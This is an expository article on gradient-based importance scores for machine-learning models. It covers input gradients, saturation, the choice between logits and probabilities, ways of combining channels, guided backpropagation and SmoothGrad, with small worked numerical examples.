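# Gradient-based importance scores and the computational choices that change them

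## What an input gradient measures

A gradient-based importance score uses the derivative of a machine-learning model's output to score how much each part of an input mattered to one decision. Researchers and engineers compute these scores for image classifiers, language models and models of tabular data, mostly to find out what a prediction was based on. The calculation is routine calculus, but the user must choose which output to differentiate, whether to keep the sign of the result, whether to average over neighbouring inputs, and what to compare the input with. Two people who make different choices can rank the same features in opposite orders for the same model.

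### The slopes of a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one number for each class. A feature may be the brightness of a pixel, a column in a table, or a word, which a language model first converts into numbers. The raw output for a class is called its logit and can be any real number. A last step turns logits into probabilities. For two classes, this step is usually the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any score z to a number between 0 and 1 (Ye, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). With more classes, networks use the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all the classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the sum depends on every logit, a class can gain probability with no change in its own logit if another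 class's logit falls.

A partial derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in one feature while the others stay fixed. If raising a pixel's value by 0.001 raises the logit by 0.002, the partial derivative is about 2. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives of a chosen output, one for each feature. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the gradient for an image as representing "how much difference a tiny change in each pixel" would make to the score for a class.

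The case for treating the input gradient as a measure of importance starts from linear models, where the logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The derivative for each feature is its weight, which is the same at every input, and people have long used these weights as a guide to which features matter. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but near any given input, a weighted sum plus a constant approximates its logit well, and the weights are the entries of the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justified its image maps in this way. The approximation holds only near the input, and the gradient does not indicate how far it extends.

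### One backward pass

The backward pass avoids nearly all the work of finding the gradient by nudging each feature in turn and running the model again. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and with nudging each would need its own run.

The computer first runs the model forwards and stores every intermediate value. It then works backwards through the operations from the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. At each operation, it applies the chain rule, multiplying the derivative so far by the operation's local derivative. If a value feeds into several later operations, the computer adds the derivatives that come back from each. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the function ln(x1) + x1·x2 − sin(x2) at the point (2, 5). There, x2 affects the output through both the product and the sine term. The product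 contributes a derivative of 2 and the sine term contributes −cos(5), or about −0.28, so the total is about 1.72. The same backward pass gives 5.5 for x1.

For a single output, computing the whole gradient takes less than six times as many operations as running the function once, and typically two or three times as many, however many features there are. In a timing test with 50 variables, the survey found that the backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation, while nudging took nearly 29 times as long as one evaluation. The backward method uses more memory, however, because the intermediate values it stores accumulate. Neural network training already uses this procedure, called backpropagation, to find how the error responds to the network's internal weights. Computing an input gradient means holding the weights fixed and continuing the backward pass to the input, so anyone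 equipped to train a model can do it with a line or two of code.

### Attributions and heatmaps

An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction. A heatmap shows an attribution as a picture, with one shade or colour for each pixel, and many papers call it a saliency map or sensitivity map. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, list attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as words the literature uses for the same thing. But sensitivity and contribution have different meanings in ordinary speech, and much of the argument over gradient scores is about whether a measure of sensitivity can be used as a measure of contribution.

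In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) gave an early general definition, in which the explanation of a two-class classifier's prediction is the gradient of the predicted probability at the data point. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. They tested this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, using 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures cause mutations, and nine of the ten had positive gradients across the test compounds. Five others, known to counteract the harmful ones, all had negative gradients. Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, but the gradient was just below zero for steroids containing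 them, which agrees with an established finding that steroids are immune to the effect. This is firmer support than a heatmap usually gets, because the gradients were checked against known chemistry rather than judged by eye.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to deep image networks four years later. They differentiated the logit of the winning class in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and for each pixel kept the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. The resulting maps highlighted objects well enough to serve as a starting point for locating them. In a 2013 competition, the method had an error rate of 46.4 percent without training on object locations, against 29.9 percent for the winner. So the gradient contains information about where an object lies. But the competition scored bounding boxes, so its results can't show whether the gradient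 correctly ranks individual pixels within the bright region.

The most common practical use is to catch a model that relies on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data for an irrelevant reason. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that saliency maps for chest X-ray models often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections of positive and negative images. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that maps made by plain backpropagation of the gradient highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, and treated these as possible shortcuts.

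A map like this gives grounds for suspicion, which changing the input can confirm. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) did this for a classifier whose relevance map for a picture of a horse centred on a copyright watermark in the corner. (Relevance maps pass the output back through the model by a different rule from the gradient's.) Editing out the watermark stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the car a horse.

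### Kinks and saturation

Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is therefore 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The other operations in a basic network are weighted sums, so as long as no ReLU switches on or off, the entire network amounts to one weighted sum of its inputs, with a constant gradient. This divides the space of possible inputs into pieces, and the gradient jumps at the borders between them. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) studies these pieces. The network's output resembles the surface of a cut gemstone, with flat, mostly tilted facets that meet at edges. A tiny network that computes the "exclusive or" of two inputs, an example in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), has three such pieces, while networks of practical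 size have far too many to list.

Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of an edge can have quite different gradients. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a single ReLU that outputs 0 until its input reaches 10. The gradient is 0 just below 10 and 1 just above it, though the output barely changes. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) calls such derivatives "inherently unstable".

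A second difficulty is saturation, the flattening of a model's output once a feature is strong enough. Where the output is flat, the gradient is near zero even for a feature that matters. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs, both equal to 1, where the output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays level. Both partial derivatives are zero. Removing either input alone changes nothing, because the other suffices, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that such units can still leave stretches where the gradient is uniformly tiny. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged from the outset that their approach yields no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat.

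Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested for this effect in a 22-layer image classifier by gradually brightening thirty random photographs from black to full intensity. The probability of the top class levelled off for all thirty, in most cases by a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off too, so the softmax was not the cause. These flat curves do not prove that every pixel's derivative is small, since large positive and negative derivatives could cancel. For one photograph, of a reflex camera, they also tracked the average absolute value of the derivatives, which fell almost to zero near full brightness.

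In the same photograph, most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability of "reflex camera" rose from 0.9938 to 0.9966. This one picture is enough to show that the prediction does not always depend on the pixels ranked highest by gradient.

### An example with two features

A function small enough to check by hand shows the same gap:

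f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2, at the input (2, 1).

Here f stands for a logit. Its first term grows with x1 until x1 reaches 1 and then stays constant, and its second term grows steadily with x2. At (2, 1), the output is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

The first term is a one-unit network, since min(x1, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, also at the value 2, to show how a gradient can miss a feature. On the forward pass, the ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0. Its local slope there is 0, so the backward pass multiplies the derivative arriving from the output by 0, and the gradient for x1 is 0. The second term passes back 0.3, so the input gradient is (0, 0.3).

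Setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.3, while setting x2 to zero lowers it only to 1. Relative to zero, x1 therefore contributes 1.0 of the 1.3 and x2 contributes 0.3, yet x1 has a score of 0 and x2 ranks first. A small change in x1 can reverse this ranking. At x1 = 0.9, the output is 1.2 and the gradient is (1, 0.3), so x1 ranks first. At x1 = 1.1, the output is 1.3 and the gradient is (0, 0.3), so x2 ranks first.

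The gradient is correct. Moving x1 from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1.3, so a user who wants to change the output with a small adjustment would need to adjust x2. The mistake is to conclude that x1 contributed nothing to the output because a tiny change in it has no effect.

"Importance" can mean the slope at the input, which here is (0, 0.3). It can also mean the average slope nearby, which SmoothGrad estimates by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Or it can mean a feature's share of the change in output between a starting point and the input, which Integrated Gradients computes by integrating the gradient along the straight line between them.

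## Importance as the slope at the input, and the choices it still leaves

Defining importance as the slope at the input has advantages. A single backward pass computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding error and the rare input that sits exactly on a kink, while a method that samples noisy inputs gives an estimate that varies from run to run. The user also doesn't have to choose a noise level, baseline, path or number of steps.

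The gradient also depends only on the function that the model computes, so two networks with different wiring have the same gradients if they return the same output for every input. Sarpong and Commey list this property, implementation invariance, among the axioms for comparing attribution methods. Gradients are also easy to interpret. Simonyan and colleagues interpret the pixels with the largest derivatives as those where the smallest change has the greatest effect on the class score, and anyone can test this by changing a pixel slightly and running the model again.

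A slope is always the slope of a particular output, and a list of 150,528 derivatives still has to be converted into a picture or a ranking of pixels. The user makes several choices to get from the model to the heatmap, and most of them can change which features rank highest.

### Which output to differentiate

Many researchers differentiate the logit of the predicted class, while others differentiate its probability. The two gradients can have opposite signs. Suppose one class has the logit f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2, the function from the last section, and a rival class has the logit 0.4·x2. At the input (2, 1), the logits are 1.3 and 0.4, and the softmax probabilities are 0.711 and 0.289. The derivative with respect to x2 is +0.3 for the first class's logit but about −0.021 for its probability.

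Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general formula. For a class c with logit z_c and probability p_c, it amounts to

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i p_i · ∂z_i/∂x).

The sum is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, so a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than this average. For x2, the average is 0.711 × 0.3 + 0.289 × 0.4, or about 0.329, which is more than the class's own slope of 0.3. The gradient of the probability is therefore 0.711 × (0.3 − 0.329), or about −0.021. Both gradients are correct, because raising x2 raises the class's logit but raises the rival's logit faster. A large change in x2 works in the same direction here, since setting x2 to zero raises the class's probability from 0.711 to 0.731.

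Simonyan and colleagues chose logits because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. They gave this reason for a different task, generating an image typical of a class, and found that maximising the probability produced less striking pictures. For a heatmap, this dependence on the other classes can be a reason to use the probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) argues that differentiating after the softmax helps explain why the model chose one class over the others, which is often what the user wants to know.

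Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a deeper objection to logits in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax fraction by e^g, which cancels. The probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same at every input. But each logit's gradient gains the gradient of g, which can be anything. In the example, adding g = 2·x1 to both logits changes the first logit's gradient from (0, 0.3) to (2, 0.3), so x1 now ranks first, while the gradient of the probability is still (0, −0.021).

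For whichever output the user differentiates, the gradient depends only on the function computed. But two networks with identical probabilities can have quite different logits, and the usual training loss is the same for both because it depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce the same probabilities and very different logit heatmaps, though they don't measure how often that happens. They recommend differentiating probabilities in general, and logits for methods whose gradients tend to vanish.

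Logit heatmaps often show the object, which is odd if logit gradients could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also measures how typical an image is of its class (formally, it is the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant), and that heatmaps look sensible when this measure fits the real images. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on small photographs from 100 classes, adding a loss term that improved or worsened the fit. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured the networks' accuracy. The heatmaps of the better-fitting network were among the best at identifying pixels it did not need, and those of the worse-fitting network were the worst.

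In a second experiment, heatmaps from the better-fitting network identified an ordinary network's dispensable pixels more accurately than the ordinary network's own heatmaps did. This makes it harder to read a logit heatmap as a record of how one particular network decides. But networks trained only to have small gradients also did well, so smoothness may explain the results as well as typicality does. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can.

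Using the loss or the probability instead removes this particular freedom, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a fine ripple to the loss can still change its slope a great deal while barely changing its value. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 1,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 and the slope by as much as 1. Probabilities also flatten out near 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example with two redundant cues, in which removing one lowers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The log-odds avoid this compression and, unlike a single logit, don't change when the same function is added to every logit.

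For the gradient at a single input, using the raw logit instead of the probability, log-probability or log-odds can change the order of features by strength, but choosing among those three can't. By the chain rule, their gradients differ only by a positive factor that all the features share. The training loss, which *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also considers as an output, is the log-probability of the correct class with its sign reversed, so it gives the same order for that class.

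Methods that average gradients over several inputs lose this guarantee, because the shared factor varies from one input to the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used Integrated Gradients to rank the tokens (words and word pieces) in 120 questions put to a language model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57 between the logit and log-probability rankings, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

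Experiments on images don't consistently favour either logits or probabilities. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained classifiers to change their prediction whenever a planted pattern appeared, so they knew which pixels were important. For the plain gradient and its close relatives, neither output was better on every dataset, though logits were better at locating the pattern. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. However, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its own variant of Integrated Gradients did worse with logits in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

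### Sign, absolute value or square

Ranking features by the signed derivative puts those that most raise the output at the top and those that most lower it at the bottom. Ranking by absolute value ignores the direction. With the probability gradient of (0, −0.021), x1 ranks first by signed value and x2 by absolute value.

Smilkov and colleagues think that whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value depends on the data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient counts in favour of the class and it makes sense to keep the sign. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest that this is because the sign there depends on context. The gradient would be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background,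 even though both are balls.

A clearer picture can still be wrong, so clarity is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image, then checked whether the planted pattern still controlled the prediction. Taking absolute values improved all three gradient-based methods they tested, on all three image datasets.

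Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that some pixels count against a class, so blanking them out raises its score. They left absolute-value maps out of their comparison for this reason. In the test on chemical compounds described earlier, the sign was the main result. But on Inception V3, a large classifier of photographs, they found that gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a pixel's effect poorly, so discarding it there may lose little useful information.

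With one derivative per pixel, squaring ranks the pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, but a pixel with twice the slope appears four times as strong, so a few pixels dominate the picture. Adding or averaging squares can change the order, as in the L2 norm below and the squared form of SmoothGrad.

### From channels and embeddings to one score

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each channel. A word in a language model has hundreds or thousands, one for each number in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. The user has to reduce these to one score. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares. Two made-up pixels show how far the common rules can disagree:

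| | Red, green, blue | Sum | Largest absolute value | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 4, −4, 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Pixel B | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 5.2 |

Pixel B ranks first by the sum and the L1 norm, while pixel A ranks first by the largest absolute value and the L2 norm. Each rule measures the effect of a different small change to the pixel. The sum gives the effect of raising all three channels equally, which brightens the pixel. In pixel A, the effects of red and green cancel. The largest absolute value gives the effect of changing only the most sensitive channel. The L1 norm gives the greatest possible effect when each channel can move one small step up or down, and the L2 norm gives the greatest possible effect when the colour moves a fixed small distance in colour space.

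The sum is hard to justify for words, because raising every number in an embedding by the same amount doesn't correspond to any natural change in the word, whereas brightening a pixel is a natural change. The mean has the same problem, since it is the sum divided by the number of dimensions.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared these rules on text classifiers in a test with a known answer. They inserted invented tokens that determined the label into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on two tokens appearing together, or on their order. They trained BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word, on the modified data. On texts with the invented tokens, these models were almost always right, while models trained on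 the original data did no better than chance, so the tokens must have driven the predictions. A good attribution should therefore rank the invented tokens first.

For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms ranked between 87 and 100 percent of the invented tokens at the top, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut. The mean of the same derivatives ranked only 34 to 46 percent there. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, using the mean, found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13 percent of the time. The norms were much less reliable for the LSTM, where they found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between norm and mean for BERT is too large to dismiss.

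Using probabilities instead of logits made almost no difference to these gradient scores. In these two-class models, the probability depends on a single logit and always rises with it, so the two gradients rank the tokens alike and the test could hardly have shown a difference. The result doesn't apply to models with many classes.

Researchers still use different rules. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists earlier work that uses the mean, the L1 norm or the L2 norm. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the L1 norm for the gradient and the L2 norm for the gradient multiplied by the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) prefers the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm, because the scores of word pieces then add up to a score for the whole word. It tries both and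 reports only the better result, so readers can't tell how much the choice mattered.

### Multiplying by the input

Some methods multiply each derivative by the feature's value to get a score called gradient times input. The argument for this comes from linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's weight times its value is exactly the amount it adds to the output.

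Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with investments of x1 and x2 dollars that together grow to 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so another dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would yield $105,000 and the second only $10,000, so multiplying the gradient by the input reverses the ranking. The gradient shows where to invest the next dollar, which Ancona and colleagues call local attribution, while the product shows how much each investment contributed to the total, which they call global attribution.

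Smilkov and colleagues accept the linear argument but raise an objection about images. If black is encoded as 0, a black pixel scores 0 whatever its gradient. The heatmap will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball correctly. An encoding from −1 for black to 1 for white would instead give mid-grey pixels a score of 0, so the score depends on which shade is encoded as 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input also tends to make heatmaps sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge between black and white can produce an edge in the heatmap even where the gradients have none.

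In a nonlinear model, gradient times input can also fail to reflect how much each feature contributes, which was the reason for multiplying by the input. At (2, 1) in the two-feature example, the gradient of f is (0, 0.3) and gradient times input is (0 × 2, 0.3 × 1) = (0, 0.3), so x1 still scores zero despite its large contribution.

For words, the usual version multiplies each dimension of the gradient by the same dimension of the embedding and adds up the results. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, this found between 29 and 59 percent of the invented tokens for BERT, far fewer than the norms did. For the LSTM, it found every single-token shortcut and usually beat the norms on two-token shortcuts. A user who tested the method only on the LSTM would have greatly overestimated how well it works on BERT.

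### Capping before drawing

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the brightest shade stands for the largest gradient, the other pixels may look almost black. They therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, so the top 1 percent of pixels all appear in the same shade.

When gradients are capped at the 99th percentile, about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image are shown at full brightness. If the largest gradient is 20 times the 99th percentile, a pixel at that percentile gets 5 percent of full brightness without the cap and full brightness with it. The cap helps viewers see which regions have high gradients, but it hides the order of the 500 highest pixels, so anyone comparing rankings should do so before capping. Each heatmap also has its own cap, so equal brightness in two heatmaps doesn't mean equal gradients.

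### Changing the backward pass

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation alter the calculation itself. Both treat a ReLU differently from the ordinary backward pass. Let x be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and R the number that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass. In each method, the ReLU passes back either R or 0:

| Method | The ReLU passes R back if |
|---|---|
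| Ordinary gradient | x is positive |
| Deconvolution | R is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | x and R are both positive |

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used deconvolution to reconstruct the patterns that units inside an image network respond to. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the method also keeps the reconstruction non-negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combined this rule with the ordinary backpropagation rule to make guided backpropagation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested each altered rule both on every ReLU and only on those in convolutional layers, so a user of guided backpropagation also has to choose which ReLUs to apply it to.

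The altered rules keep only evidence in favour of an output. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that under guided backpropagation a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output through active ReLUs, with a positive derivative at every step. Many more pixels therefore score zero than with the ordinary gradient. In side-by-side comparisons by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced the sharpest heatmaps, but it was prone to fail on images with a uniform background and was the weakest at distinguishing two objects of different classes in the same image. Later tests that randomise a network's weights raise further doubts about it.

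*Striving for Simplicity* acknowledges that the two methods "do not compute a true gradient". As a result, they lose implementation invariance. In the two-feature example, a network can compute min(x1, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) or as x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1), which are equal for every x1. The last section used the first version, whose ReLU is off at x1 = 2. Guided backpropagation, like the ordinary gradient, passes nothing back through that ReLU, so the scores are (0, 0.3).

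In the second version, the ReLU receives 1, so it is on, and the minus sign in front of it makes the value arriving from above −1. In the ordinary gradient, this −1 cancels the +1 from the separate x1 term. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 and keeps the +1, so the scores are (1, 0.3). Deconvolution gives the same results as guided backpropagation in both versions. Both methods therefore rank the two features in opposite orders for two networks that give the same output for every input, while the ordinary gradient is (0, 0.3) for both networks.

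### When the slope is zero

The main objection to using the slope as a measure of importance is saturation, which makes x1 look unimportant in the two-feature example. Almost none of the choices above helps. The slope for x1 is 0 for both the logit and the probability, and it stays 0 after taking the absolute value, squaring or multiplying by the input. Guided backpropagation assigns x1 some importance in one of the two networks, but only because of how that network happens to be wired. This matters in practice because people use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, and a heatmap might not show a shortcut strong enough to push the output onto a flat stretch.

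Defenders of the gradient can reply that a slope of zero correctly describes how the output responds to a small change in the input, and the distinction Ancona and colleagues draw between local and global attribution supports them. A local attribution shows how to change the input to get a desired change in the output. People need this information to build adversarial examples, which are inputs minimally altered to make a model go wrong. But Ancona and colleagues also think that someone who asks for an explanation usually wants to know what difference a feature's presence makes, and the slope can be badly wrong about that.

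The objection shows that saturation can hide important features from the gradient, but not how often it does. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, BERT relied on the invented tokens and classified the texts containing them almost perfectly. The gradient norms still ranked those tokens near the top nearly every time, so saturation evidently didn't hide them. This is good evidence that gradient norms find short lexical shortcuts in one kind of text classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that they work on photographs, where gradients have faded as the image approached full brightness.

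The defenders' reply also holds only for tiny changes. At x1 = 1.05, the slope for x1 is 0, but lowering x1 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.05.

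## Importance as the average slope near the input

Averaging the slope over nearby inputs can give credit to a feature that the plain gradient misses. At x1 = 1.05, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves x1 below 1 in about 31 percent of draws. The slope is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the average slope is about 0.31. SmoothGrad averages slopes this way, but the user has to choose how much noise to add, how many noisy copies to use and how to combine their gradients.

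### Slopes that change between identical-looking images

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad to clean up heatmaps, where bright pixels are often scattered across the image. They suspect that many of these pixels come from small, essentially meaningless fluctuations in the derivatives. Ordinary training does not force a network's derivatives to vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump. They argue that if a derivative changes sharply between images that no person can tell apart, its local average is more informative than its value at any one of those images.

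To demonstrate the fluctuations, they added a single random change, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a whole photograph. They then computed the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from the original image to the changed one. They divided each derivative by the largest one in the same gradient, to check that the changes were large relative to the rest of the heatmap. All three derivatives changed significantly, although the first and last images look the same to a person and the network classified every image on the line correctly.

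The demonstration covers one pixel, one photograph and one random direction, so it shows that such fluctuations occur but not how common they are or whether they are meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture and accept that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad on its own heatmaps, still describes the question as uncertain.

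### Noise level and number of samples

To compute SmoothGrad, the user adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, finds the input gradient of the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²).

This takes n backward passes instead of one. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a fraction of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value. They recommend 10 to 20 percent, or 25 to 51 for pixel values from 0 to 255. They saw little change in the heatmaps beyond 50 samples. They chose these values by eye, using a network that classifies photographs, and they warn that the ideal noise level depends on the image. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's heatmaps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. The improvement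 was greatest for objects on a uniform background.

The recommended noise, with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range, is much stronger than the noise in the single-pixel demonstration. The demonstration's standard deviation of 0.01 is at most 1 percent of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, as they usually do. Noise at 10 to 20 percent is easy to see. The argument about indistinguishable images therefore supports averaging over weak noise, but only the appearance of the heatmaps supports averaging over noise this strong.

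The word "nearby" is also misleading for an image of 150,528 numbers. With σ at 15 percent of the range, almost every noisy copy lies at a distance of about 0.15 × √150,528, or 58, from the original. On this scale, changing one colour channel of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum is a distance of 1. SmoothGrad therefore averages over a thin shell around the image and takes almost no samples close to it.

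### The exact gradient of a blurred model

SmoothGrad has a precise meaning even if the conjecture about meaningless fluctuations is wrong. Let f_σ(x) be the average output of the model over all noisy copies of x. This function is a blurred version of the model. Adding a small amount h to one feature shifts every noisy copy by the same h, so

[f_σ(x + h) − f_σ(x)] / h = average of [f(x + ε + h) − f(x + ε)] / h.

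As h shrinks, the left side becomes the slope of the blurred model, and the right side becomes the average slope of the original model. Kinks don't affect this average because the random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on one. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of the blurred model. Like the plain gradient, it is implementation invariant.

In the two-feature example, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1), the slope for x1 is 1 when the noise takes x1 below 1 and 0 otherwise. SmoothGrad's score for x1 is therefore the probability that this happens, which is 0.159 at σ = 1 and 0.309 at σ = 2. The score for x2 is always 0.3, so x1 ranks above x2 only when σ exceeds about 1.9. The score for x1 stays below 0.5 for any σ, although setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 1.

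The blurred model also differs from the real one. At (2, 1), the real model outputs 1.3, while the blurred model outputs 1.22 at σ = 1 and 0.90 at σ = 2. More noise gives x1 more credit, but the resulting scores describe a function that is less like the real model.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive the same identity from convolution, the operation used to blur photographs. They extend it to other kernels, which are rules for weighting the neighbours, and construct four alternatives to the Gaussian. The kernel alone determines the value that the average approaches as the number of samples grows. Despite the title, no axiom in the framework singles out one kernel or width, so the framework explains the effect of a user's choice without identifying a best one. Its formal definition also requires weights to be exactly zero beyond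 some distance. A Gaussian doesn't meet this condition, but the identity still holds for it.

SmoothGrad's scores can also be interpreted without derivatives. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a feature's expected score is the covariance between the noisy feature and the model's output, divided by σ². This is the feature's weight in the linear model that best fits the outputs of the noisy copies by least squares. SmoothGrad can therefore be estimated by running the model without computing its gradients, though the fitted version needed more samples in the paper's experiments. As σ approaches zero, the fitted weights approach the plain gradient, a limit that *GLIME* (2023) also derives.

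Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad's scores change gradually as the input changes. The scores at two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where G is the largest size the gradient can reach. In the two-feature example, moving x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 reversed the plain gradient's ranking. At σ = 1, the same move lowers the average slope for x1 only from 0.54 to 0.46, and x1 ranks first at both points.

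SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, although Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that it does not. They expand the average as a Taylor series and get the plain gradient plus terms that contain higher derivatives and grow with σ. They find no separate smoothing term, but these extra terms smooth the gradient. For a single feature with slope g, the first of them is (σ²/2)·g″, which is negative at a peak of g and positive at a dip, so it lowers peaks and fills dips.

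The series also requires a function with many derivatives. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks lack them but reply that a network can approximate a smooth function. At (2, 1), however, every derivative of min(x1, 1) is zero, so the series gives x1 a score of 0 at every noise level, while the correct score at σ = 1 is 0.159.

### Squares, variances and noisy weights

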